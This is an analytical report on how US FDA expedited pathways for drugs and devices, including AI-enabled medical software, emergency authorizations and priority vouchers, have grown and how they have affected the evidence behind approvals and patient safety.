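Orphan drugs rose from 35% of the total in 2008 to 51% in 2021. If orphan drugs and drugs for common diseases had each kept their 2008 rates, this shift would have raised the overall share going through the programmes from 42% to 54%. The actual share was 75%, so the shift explains about 12 of the 32 percentage points, or only about 5 if calculated with the 2021 rates. Nearly all of the remaining rise came from drugs for common diseases, which went through the programmes more than three times as often as before. There were only 17 such pairs in 2008, so the exact size of that increase is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large one.

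Drugs for cancer and orphan diseases don't account for all use of the programmes. Cancer drugs use them heavily, in 139 of 150 pairs from 2008 to 2021. But of the 17 drugs in 2025 that treated neither cancer nor an orphan disease, 9 still used a programme. They included a painkiller, an antibiotic for gonorrhoea and a cream for chronic hand eczema. All of these may be useful medicines, and the eczema cream had only fast track status. But they show how far the programmes now reach beyond the AIDS epidemic, which prompted the first of them.

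Companies also have some control over the mix. Monge and colleagues note that cancers can be split into genetic subtypes with fewer than 200,000 patients each. Splitting them has a good biological basis, because a drug may work only against one mutation, but it also turns one common disease into several rare ones.

### Statutes, fees and company strategy

Congress has widened the choice of routes several times, including in 2012, when it created the breakthrough designation. That designation had almost no direct effect on the share of drugs that used a programme, because it mostly gave further help to drugs already on a faster route. In Monge and colleagues' study, 114 of the 115 pairs with breakthrough status also had another programme.

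Loose criteria may have mattered more than new programmes. Rodriguez-Monguio, Seoane-Vazquez and Powers, in *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time*, write that the expedited routes don't require evidence that a drug meets an unmet need or outperforms existing treatments. That seems too broad, since priority review and breakthrough status both depend on an expected improvement. But the FDA judges that improvement before the evidence is complete. It also decides which conditions count as serious, and in 2008 it gave priority review to Latisse, a drug for sparse eyelashes.

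The fees that companies pay the FDA may be another reason for the wider use of faster routes. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay for the review of their drugs, and the agency commits to deadlines in return. Congress created priority review in the same act. Fees could have this effect because they pay for the staff who run the faster routes, and because they make the agency depend on companies that want quick decisions.

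Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the act introduced fees to 10.0 months between 2012 and 2024. Faster normal reviews should have reduced demand for the programmes, because a shortcut then saves less time. The timing doesn't fit very well either, because the sharp rise among drugs for common diseases came after 2008, when companies had been paying fees for more than 15 years. Fees have gone up substantially at each renewal, so they could still have contributed. None of these studies can isolate the act's effect, because it covered the whole industry at once and left no similar companies without fees for comparison.

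The evidence for company strategy is more direct. Demand for breakthrough status was strong. The FDA had predicted that two to four drugs a year would receive it. Kesselheim and colleagues report that the FDA received nearly 250 requests in the first two years and granted 68, or about 34 a year. The FDA did not grant every request, but it still granted roughly ten times as many as it had expected. Four of the first 12 breakthrough drugs to reach the market treated the same type of leukaemia, and they doubt that one disease could have had four true breakthroughs so quickly.

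Companies can also apply for several programmes at different stages of development, sometimes to different offices within the FDA. In Monge and colleagues' study, 44% of pairs had at least two programmes and 13 had all four. This could be because companies apply for every programme available, or because the best drugs qualify on several grounds. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of refused requests as well as successful ones.

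The studies also leave out drugs that the FDA turned down. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications filed in fiscal year 2024 and 68% of standard ones, according to its preliminary figures. If companies had submitted equal numbers of each, priority drugs would have made up 53% of those approvals. Leaving out rejected drugs therefore inflates the priority share, but by much too little to account for the rise.

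### Whether the drugs were more innovative

Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that the growing use of the FDA's faster routes came from drugs that were potentially less innovative. They compared "first in class" drugs, meaning the first of their type to be approved, with later drugs of the same type. The share using at least one programme rose only among the later drugs, so the growth probably does not reflect better science.

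Two findings that seem to contradict Kesselheim's can be true alongside it. *The Potential Benefit of Expedited Development and Approval Programs in Precision Medicine* reports that first-in-class drugs had an average of 2.23 expedited programmes, compared with 1.61 for all new drugs. Nordyke and colleagues found that about 40% of new drugs were first in class, with a rising trend since 2020, and argue that innovation is stable or increasing. First-in-class drugs may get the most help at any given time while other drugs account for most of the growth in programme use.

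The 2025 lists fit this pattern. Of the 20 first-in-class drugs, 16 used a programme, compared with 17 of the 26 others. First-in-class drugs used the programmes more often, but they made up just under half of the drugs that did so.

"First in class" is also a crude measure of a drug's worth. A second drug of a type can be safer than the first, and a drug with a new mechanism may help patients no more than an older one. There may also be a ceiling effect, because if most first-in-class drugs already used a programme in the 1980s, only the share among other drugs could grow much. Kesselheim and colleagues do not say that the FDA misused a programme in any particular case, but their finding makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to scientific progress.

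### A one-month route that stalled

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster route, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that a voucher was meant to cut a review from 10–12 months to one or two, without changing the legal standard for approval. A drug could qualify on medical grounds, or because its maker moved production to the United States or made the drug more affordable. The first approval under the program was for relaunching an existing antibiotic.

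This kind of eligibility lets a government offer faster review in exchange for concessions, and critics suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example on prices. Others objected to the speed. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

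The agency awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. But it has awarded none since Marty Makary, the commissioner who launched the programme, left in May. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the FDA has shelved the programme and that career scientists again control the timing of the nine remaining reviews. The health department denies this and says that the pilot continues. The four older programmes are set out in law and continue when a commissioner leaves.

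### How similarity became the usual path for devices

Medical devices reached the same point sooner because the original law included their faster route. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA broad power to review devices before sale and divided them into three classes by risk. Devices in Class III, the riskiest, would normally need premarket approval, which requires valid scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

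Congress let thousands of devices already on sale stay on the market. It would have been unfair to make a newcomer prove far more than an established competitor selling nearly the same thing. So under section 510(k) of the food and drug law, a company could notify the FDA and sell a new device if the agency found it "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called its predicate.

The 510(k) route was meant to ease the change to a new system, but it soon became the main way for devices to reach the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court cited a 1983 congressional finding that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had entered the market as "substantially equivalent" to existing devices. The Court also noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) review.

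A standing exception let Class III devices of a type sold before 1976 use the 510(k) route until the FDA called for full applications, which took decades for many types. In *FDA Should Take Steps to Ensure That High-Risk Device Types Are Approved through the Most Stringent Premarket Review Process*, the US Government Accountability Office (2009) found that the FDA had cleared 228 Class III submissions through this route between 2003 and 2007. The FDA has since dealt with most of the remaining types.

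The Government Accountability Office also counted all the devices companies had listed with the FDA in those years. About a third had come through the 510(k) route and 1% through premarket approval. The rest, mainly simple products such as bandages, were exempt from both. So the 510(k) route is the usual path for devices the FDA reviews, but most devices get no review before sale.

A predicate can itself have reached the market by equivalence, which creates a chain. Suppose a reviewer accepts each new device as equivalent if it performs no more than 3% worse than its predicate. After ten steps, the latest device could perform 26% worse than the first, although no reviewer approved a drop of more than 3%. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one hip implant, which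 its maker had recalled in 2010, back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to examine the 510(k) route. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not evaluate whether a device is safe and effective. Many of the original devices used for comparison had never been evaluated that way, so resembling one of them could not show that a new device was safe and effective. The institute thought the route could not be fixed and recommended replacing it. It also stressed that it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe, and doctors had used many of them for years without obvious problems. The FDA kept the route and made smaller changes.

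### AI-enabled devices

Most medical devices that use AI are programs that help doctors read scans. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI devices had more than 1,200 entries. The submission numbers on the list show that more than 95% came through 510(k). Most of the others used De Novo, a route for lower-risk devices with no suitable predicate. A De Novo device can then serve as a predicate, so one fuller review may allow many shorter ones.

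This high share does not by itself show that review is wearing down, because most of these programs carry a moderate risk and 510(k) is the normal route for such devices. A predicate that does a different job from the new device is more worrying. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the task that the AI performed often changed along the chain. Experience with a program that measures an organ is little evidence of whether a later program in the chain can find a tumour in that organ.

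Testing on patients could make up for a weak predicate, but there is often no public record of it. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, searched for published clinical evidence on 521 AI devices and found none for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Companies may have given the FDA data that they never published, so the agency could have had more evidence than these figures suggest, but doctors choosing a product could not have seen it.

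Recalls give some idea of what reviewers missed. Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests that more testing beforehand might have caught the faults. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. But a recall can be as minor as a software correction, and the fault may not be in the AI. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI component.

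Companies also update AI devices after clearance, and each significant update might once have required a new 510(k) submission. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes. The company states what it will change and how it will test the result, and updates that stay within the plan need no further clearance. This spares reviewers much repetitive work, but it also means they make the main safety decision before the updated software exists.

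## What faster drug approval did to evidence and safety

Heavy use of faster routes would do little harm if the drugs approved through them were as safe and effective as others. Accelerated approval is the best place to start checking because it clearly lowers the standard of evidence and requires follow-up studies that researchers can track.

Under accelerated approval, a company may start selling a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, but must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval into a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails or the company never finishes it. Some patients get a useful drug years earlier as a result, but others take a drug that doesn't help them.

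A company has less reason to finish a trial once its drug is on sale. Before approval, it needs good results to earn any revenue from the drug. Afterwards, a good result mostly protects existing sales, and a bad one can end them. Recruitment also gets harder, because patients who can get the new drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial where they might get the comparison treatment. Approving a drug early in exchange for a later trial therefore works only if someone makes the company finish the trial and then acts on the result.

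### What the confirmatory trials found

Cancer drugs account for more than 80% of accelerated approvals. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017, after at least five years of follow-up. Each approval covered one use of one drug. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life.

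At least nine of the 29 conversions therefore happened without that kind of proof. This can happen because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues counted between 2013 and 2023, 19 rested on longer survival, 21 on a longer time before the cancer grew, and 7 on tumour shrinkage. One came after a negative trial. There is a case for accepting slower tumour growth, because it can spare patients symptoms and because survival is hard to compare when patients in the control group later switch to the new drug. But a company that meets its follow-up duty with another surrogate has still not shown the clinical benefit that the follow-up was meant to confirm.

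The 43% figure counts seven drugs with unfinished trials among those that had not shown a benefit. Without those seven, 20 of 39 (51%) showed a benefit. However, OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* notes that the team relied on published survival and quality-of-life data, which could make the drugs look better than they are. Advisory Board (2024) quotes Cliff as saying that "plenty of these drugs end up being good drugs," and he wanted to know sooner which ones.

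Newer counts give similar percentages. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs that got accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA had converted 33 of the original approvals to regular approval, 11 had ended in withdrawal and 8 were unchanged. Many of these drugs were also in the earlier study, so this is not independent confirmation. *Exposure to US cancer drugs with lack of confirmed benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and Wang, 2023) counted 15 withdrawals among 65 approvals, or 23%. Some drugs should fail if the FDA accepts weaker evidence, so a withdrawal rate of this size is not a bad sign in itself. A rate near zero would suggest that nobody was acting on failed trials.

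Late confirmatory trials are more worrying. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. In 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, though some of the others were not due yet. An approval that continues years after its trial was due is a standing exception, and patients and insurers keep paying for the drug.

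There is weak evidence that the FDA has become quicker to end such cases. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a summary by AACR, the cancer research society where Cliff presented the findings, reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. But the study ended in 2023, so it missed any later withdrawals of 2017 drugs, and part of the fall comes from this cut-off. The time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years over the same period. The cut-off cannot explain that rise, because it would have made conversion look faster for the drugs approved later.

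### Lartruvo

Accelerated approval worked roughly as Congress intended in the case of Lartruvo, Eli Lilly's drug for soft-tissue sarcoma. The FDA approved it in 2016 after a trial of 133 patients. Median survival was 26.5 months with Lartruvo and chemotherapy, compared with 14.7 months with chemotherapy alone. A gain of nearly a year is extraordinary in this disease. Patricia Keegan, the FDA official responsible, later said that her team had not known how to weigh the study's confounding data against the apparent benefit. "We were aware it was imperfect," she said, according to Advisory Board's *'A new normal'*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

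The results of the confirmatory trial came out in January 2019. Median survival was 20.4 months with Lartruvo and 19.7 months without it, a difference of about three weeks that could easily be chance. Lilly announced in April that it would take the drug off the market. The first trial had shown a gain of nearly 12 months. In the second, patients on Lartruvo lived about six months less than in the first, and patients on chemotherapy alone lived five months longer. The first trial had so few patients that chance had probably raised survival in the Lartruvo group and lowered it in the chemotherapy group. The FDA was misled mainly by that trial's small size, not by a surrogate endpoint, since the trial had measured survival directly.

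The follow-up requirement worked in this case. Lilly had begun recruiting for the larger trial before the approval, the results came in a little over two years, and the company acted on them within months. Even so, for two and a half years patients took a drug that added side effects and cost but no measurable benefit.

Other early approvals turned out very well. The FDA approved Gleevec for leukaemia in 2001 based on its effect on cancer cells, and it later proved to greatly improve long-term survival. Early access to drugs for HIV and hepatitis also helped many patients. The *Journal* found that by 2019, a minority of expedited cancer drugs had shown such clear success. Of 34 that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2014, 26% had evidence of significantly longer survival, compared with 19% of the 42 approved from 2015 to 2018, though there had been less time to gather evidence on the later drugs.

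Whether early access is worth these failures depends on what patients could take instead. Suppose a drug adds six months of life if it works and takes away one month, through side effects, if it doesn't. With a 43% chance of working, the average patient gains 0.43 × 6 − 0.57 × 1, or about two months. Early approval helps the average patient as long as the chance is above one in seven. Now suppose a good treatment already exists, and patients who forgo it for a useless new drug lose five months. The average becomes 0.43 × 6 − 0.57 × 5, a small loss. A standard of evidence that is right for a disease with no treatment can therefore be wrong for one that doctors can already treat. The calculation also assumes that the failures eventually leave the market, since a useless drug that stays on sale keeps taking a month of life from each patient who uses it.

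Some insurers would rather change companies' incentives. Michael Sherman, then chief medical officer of the insurer Harvard Pilgrim, proposed that a third party set the price of such drugs and that makers get paid only if the drugs prove effective. Under that rule, a company would lose money by finishing its trial late.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Accelerated approval changes how much evidence the FDA needs. Other researchers have studied whether faster review alone, under the same evidence standard, lets dangerous drugs through. They can't simply compare fast reviews with slow ones, because reviewers may move faster on urgently needed drugs, which often carry greater risks.

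Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, tried to get round this by using the review deadlines that the FDA accepted in 1992 in return for company fees. A drug's deadline depends on when its maker applied and which review timetable it falls under, not on dangers that nobody has discovered yet. If reviewers rush to meet the deadline, drugs approved in the last two months before it should have more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Carpenter and colleagues found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs were later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

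The FDA challenged the data, and Carpenter published a 151-page reply with the raw figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many more. The link remained in the revised analysis, but the rate for the other 226 drugs rose from 3% to 5%. That is an increase from about 7 drugs to about 11, so a few overlooked warnings would be enough to produce the whole change. With so few serious events, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

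Correcting the warnings does not solve the main problem with the design. The deadline may be arbitrary, but reviewers decide when to finish before it. They can approve an easy application early, while a doubtful one takes until the last week, so difficult drugs will collect near the deadline even if nobody hurries. Drugs approved soon after the deadline offer one test. If difficulty explains everything, they should have the worst record, since they took the longest. If haste is to blame, they should do better than drugs approved just before the deadline, because reviewers took the extra time. But there are few such drugs, and a manager who lets a deadline pass may have unusual reasons for doing so.

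Calendar deadlines help with this problem because the end of the year falls at a different stage of each review. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19% of drug approvals come in December, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved just before such informal deadlines are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths, even among drugs for the same type of disease approved in the same year. This makes haste a more likely cause, though reviewers could still be choosing which difficult cases to clear before the holidays.

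### Label changes after expedited approval

*Safety related label changes for new drugs after approval in the US* (Mostaghim et al., 2017) compared drugs by approval route rather than approval date. Of 382 new drugs, 135 had taken an expedited route, and the study paired 96 of those with similar drugs that had taken the normal one. Pairing drugs of the same type removes some of the difference in risk, since a cancer drug is no longer compared with an allergy pill. The expedited drugs averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, 38% more than the drugs they were paired with, which implies about 0.68 a year for the normal route.

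The gap was 48% for black box warnings and contraindications, which tell doctors not to give the drug to certain patients. Doshi (2017) stressed the wide statistical range around that figure, from 7% to 106%, in *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals*. The true gap in serious warnings could be small, or the rate could be twice as high.

Pairing also leaves out the 39 expedited drugs that had no match. These were probably the most unusual ones, and a faster route may be easiest to justify for them. Two drugs of the same type can still go to very different patients. If doctors reserve the expedited drug for people who are already very ill, it will have more reports of harm even if its review was perfect.

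Expedited drugs may also get more label changes because their safety is checked more closely. Mooghali and colleagues found evidence of this among their 52 cancer drugs. Of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory trial had to include a safety analysis, 12 later got a new warning or some other safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. A new warning can therefore mean that the follow-up requirement worked, but the first patients still took the drug without knowing about the danger. The median wait for the first safety action in this group was 2.2 years.

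Shepshelovich and Amir (2018), in *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials*, discuss a finding that uses of cancer drugs approved without a randomised trial were significantly more likely to need later label changes for common side effects. This makes sense, because without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the drug or the cancer made a patient ill. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (2026) compares early and later reports of the same randomised trials. The early reports systematically understated the harm relative to the control treatment. This can't be because expedited drugs were riskier to begin with, since each drug is compared with itself. The problem applies to any approval based on immature data, expedited or not.

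### Evidence that speed did little harm

Most of the extra safety actions were mild. Of the 52 drugs Mooghali and colleagues studied, 33 gained new warnings or precautions, but only 6 got a new black box warning and 2 left the market for safety reasons. Drugs for rare diseases have a similar record. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers 214 such drugs approved between 1999 and 2018, 83.6% of which had used an expedited programme. Over a median of 6.7 years, 69% of the drugs had a safety-related label change. But only eight got a new black box warning, sales of one drug stopped temporarily, and none left the market permanently because of safety.

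These studies have no matched group of drugs from the normal route, so they can't show that faster approval did no harm. They do make it unlikely that expedited approval has often let through drugs dangerous enough to ban. *The Potential Benefit of Expedited Development and Approval Programs in Precision Medicine* cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that cancer drugs on expedited routes reached patients sooner and were about as effective as the others. But many drugs on both routes have shown an effect only on tumours, which makes it easier to find that the two groups are about equally effective.

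The safety studies suggest that faster approval means side effects are discovered after a drug goes on sale rather than before. Faster approval seems to do more damage to the evidence that drugs work. Doctors usually learn about a side effect within a few years because patients report it. But patients can't report that a drug failed to prolong their lives, because they can't know how long they would have lived without it. Only a trial can show that, and the trial is also the step companies have the most reason to delay.

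### The 2022 reform

Congress tightened this follow-up duty in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it must set the trial's conditions, such as recruitment targets and a completion date, by the time of approval. Companies now report progress about every six months instead of once a year. The act also made failing to pursue the trial diligently a separate offence and simplified the procedure for taking a drug off the market. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now withdraw approvals "more quickly" when appropriate (Medical Xpress, 2024).

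The old procedure for withdrawing approval was slow. In October 2020, after Makena's confirmatory trial had failed, FDA scientists proposed withdrawing the drug, which was meant to prevent premature birth. The company fought the proposal, and the approval didn't end until April 2023. The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, and finished in February 2024, about seven months after proposing withdrawal. But the maker had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States, so less money was at stake than with Makena.

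The FDA's power to require that confirmatory trials start early has also had a visible effect. In March 2024 the agency refused accelerated approval to odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron, because the company had made too little progress enrolling patients in those trials. The FDA held a large company to the requirement before approval, while the company still had a strong incentive to move quickly.

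It is too early to say whether fewer trials now finish late, because many that began under the new rules are not due yet. The act does not specify what counts as confirmation, so a company can still finish its trial on time, show that tumours grew more slowly and receive regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer.

### How long the priority vouchers took

The Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers were meant to speed up the review itself. The FDA's *FAQs Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* set a target of about 60 days of preparation before a company applies, a short check that the application is complete, and one to two months of review. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposes the programme, timed the first seven approvals from the public announcement of each voucher.

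| Drug | Purpose | Voucher announced | Approval announced | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | 5 May 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 3 |
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | 16 October 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 54 |
| Tecvayli, in a combination | Multiple myeloma | 15 December 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 80 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 6 November 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 112 |
| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | 6 November 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 133 |
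| Foundayo | Obesity | 6 November 2025 | 1 April 2026 | 146 |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | 16 October 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 189 |

The average of 102 days is close to the FDA's schedule, which allows 60 days for preparation and one or two months for review, or 90 to 120 days in total. Three drugs took longer than 120 days. The average also includes Bizengri, which received its voucher three days before approval, too late to have shortened the review by much. Without Bizengri, the average rises to 119 days. The time from application to decision would be a better measure, and CSPI has asked the FDA to publish it for every drug.

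### Who received the vouchers

The FDA had planned a pilot of no more than five drugs but awarded 22 vouchers. CSPI found that 10 of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. It found no stated reason for 13 of the awards, and the FDA published its selection criteria only after choosing 18 of the drugs. At least nine of the 22 already had another expedited or special status. In April 2026 President Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it awarded three within six days.

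Companies applied for a voucher with a 350-word statement. Some did not need to write one, according to *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report that draws on seven current or recent FDA employees. Senior officials contacted drugmakers themselves, and staff then had to work out how to give a voucher to a company that hadn't asked for one. When the White House was about to announce price cuts on obesity drugs, staff rushed to vet vouchers for the drugs' two manufacturers in time for the news conference.

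The programme added no staff, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA’s New Fast Drug Review Plan Comes With Trade-Offs for Pharma* pointed out, and the drug centre had lost about a fifth of its people within a year. Reviewing one drug faster therefore slowed other work. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the centre, said in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* that the burden fell on the reviewers and probably on all other applications.

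### Disputes over staff objections and safety

Perrone's sources described pressure on the review itself. Eli Lilly wanted the FDA to take one week to check that the application for its obesity pill, Foundayo, was complete. The agency normally takes 60 days for this check, but settled on two weeks. One person involved said that important chemistry data appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. That amounts to an informal waiver, and there is no sign of a record like the ones NASA kept. The health department would not discuss the application but said that reviewers could adjust timelines as needed.

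It was also unclear who made the decisions. *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, the FDA's description of the programme, assigned the decision to the usual FDA centre after discussion with a council of senior officials. Perrone's sources said the council voted on approval and staff reviewers had no vote. Two senior officials, George Tidmarsh and Sara Brenner, reportedly declined to sign approvals because they doubted the programme was legal. Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, thought the law gave the commissioner wide freedom to reorganise reviews, but expected that a later administration could easily abolish the programme.

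Reviewers slowed some decisions. In January 2026, Reuters reported from internal documents that four voucher drugs had missed their first target dates. Staff had questioned whether a measure of pain-free time in the sun was good evidence for bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, and whether people might abuse the drug. In May, CSPI still listed bitopertin as not approved. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called the delays "a very good sign" because they meant the FDA was willing to stop and check.

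Sanofi had already applied to extend the use of its diabetes drug Tzield when it received the voucher. FDA records give 21 January 2026 as the goal date for the ordinary priority review, and the voucher brought the planned decision forward to 21 November 2025. Reviewers then delayed the decision over reports of serious side effects and a death that the agency considered related to the treatment. Sanofi disputes this and told Fierce Pharma that nobody had established a causal link (*Sanofi asks to pull Tzield bid from FDA's controversial CNPV program*). After the company submitted a major amendment, the goal date moved to 21 April 2026.

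By then the staff reportedly favoured approval with suitable warnings on the label. The objection now came from Tracy Beth Høeg, a political appointee and acting head of the drug centre, who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The dispute was therefore not simply between cautious scientists and hasty politicians. Sanofi asked to leave the programme. Høeg lost her job in May, as BioSpace's *Sanofi wins type 1 diabetes nod for Tzield* recounts, and the FDA approved the new use nearly two months after the April date. The drug had been promised a one-month review, but the decision came almost five months later than planned under the ordinary priority review.

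After Commissioner Makary left in May, the council's role shrank. McGovern, citing Reuters, reports that the council did not vet the two most recent approvals, a cholesterol pill and a drug for pancreatic cancer. The cancer drug went through existing oncology procedures in about the usual time for a breakthrough therapy. Nobody can yet judge how safe the voucher drugs are, because the first approval is only a year old and was for an antibiotic that doctors already knew well. If the others follow the pattern of the cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, the typical first warning would come in 2028.

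## Emergency authorizations and what followed them

An emergency use authorization (EUA) lets people use an unapproved product only while officials say an emergency justifies it, whereas accelerated approval can become permanent. The history of EUAs therefore shows whether temporary exceptions end. The FDA issued hundreds of EUAs during the Covid-19 pandemic. It revoked one of the best known after 79 days, but about 400 tests were still under emergency authorization in 2026.

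### How an authorization begins and ends

Before the FDA can authorize individual products for emergency use, a cabinet secretary, usually the health secretary, must determine that there is a public health emergency or a significant potential for one. The health secretary must then declare that this justifies emergency use of a certain type of product. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists four such declarations for Covid-19, all from 2020. They covered tests (4 February), protective masks (2 March), other medical devices (24 March), and drugs and vaccines (27 March).

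The minimum standard of evidence for an emergency authorization is low. The statute, as quoted in JURIST's *FDA revokes emergency use authorization for 2 medications to treat COVID-19* (2020), requires the FDA to find it "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective". A normal drug approval needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials. The FDA must also conclude that the likely benefits outweigh the risks and that no adequate, approved alternative is available. It can ask for much more evidence than the minimum.

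Each authorization comes with conditions, such as giving patients information sheets and reporting any harm. The FDA can add conditions later. In September 2021 it required the makers of many Covid tests to check whether new variants made their tests less accurate, and gave them three months to update their labels.

The FDA can revoke the authorization for a single product if the legal criteria no longer hold or if public safety requires it. The health secretary can also end the declaration, which ends every authorization based on it. Until 2013 a declaration lapsed after a year unless the secretary renewed it. Congress removed that limit, so an exception now continues until officials act to end it.

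### Why it can outlast the emergency

The Covid emergency use authorizations (EUAs) stayed in effect after the public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023. FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* explains that the two rest on different laws, and that an EUA declaration doesn't depend on a public health emergency. Two months before the expiry, the health secretary had also broadened the legal basis of the Covid declarations from an emergency to include a "significant potential" for one.

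There was a good reason to keep the authorizations going, since ending the declarations overnight could have left hospitals short of tests. The FDA's first list of Covid tests that had passed a normal review contained 18, while more than 400 were on sale under EUAs, according to Medtech Insight's *New FDA List Shows 18 COVID-19 Tests With Traditional Authorization*. However, a potential emergency has no obvious end, because a virus that has caused one pandemic could always cause more trouble.

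Some older authorizations have lasted much longer. The FDA still lists tests for H7N9 bird flu and MERS that it first authorized in 2013, and Ebola tests from 2014. In July 2024 the health secretary broadened the basis for the bird flu tests to cover all influenza A viruses with pandemic potential. Commercial pressure probably doesn't explain these cases, since hardly anyone buys a test for a disease that isn't circulating. The authorizations have probably lasted because the market is too small to give companies much reason to pay for a full review, and the government still wants a test ready in case the disease arrives.

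### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorized two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for certain patients hospitalized with Covid-19. The evidence was mainly laboratory results and small, poorly controlled studies. President Trump had promoted the drugs, and critics accused the agency of putting politics ahead of science, as The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reports.

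Better evidence came on 5 June, when the researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that 25.7% of 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 patients given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result left little hope of a benefit. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June. Perrone (2020) reported in *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* that the agency now thought the drugs were unlikely to work and that evidence of serious side effects was growing.

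BARDA, the government agency that prepares medicines for emergencies, asked the FDA to end this exception, though the FDA could have done so by itself. BARDA had also requested the original authorization, as the FDA (2020) noted in its revocation letter. BARDA had no sales to protect, and the drugs were cheap, long off patent and partly donated. Makena's maker, by contrast, fought the withdrawal of its drug for more than two years. So urgency and political pressure can explain why the hydroxychloroquine exception began, and the lack of a company defending it helps to explain why it was so short. Ending it also caused little disruption because both drugs were already approved for other diseases, and doctors could still prescribe them.

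### Antibody tests

On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without even an emergency authorization. A company had to check its own test, notify the agency and say on the label that the FDA had not reviewed it. Tests flooded the market, some of them inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. The risk had seemed modest because doctors were not supposed to use the tests to diagnose a current infection.

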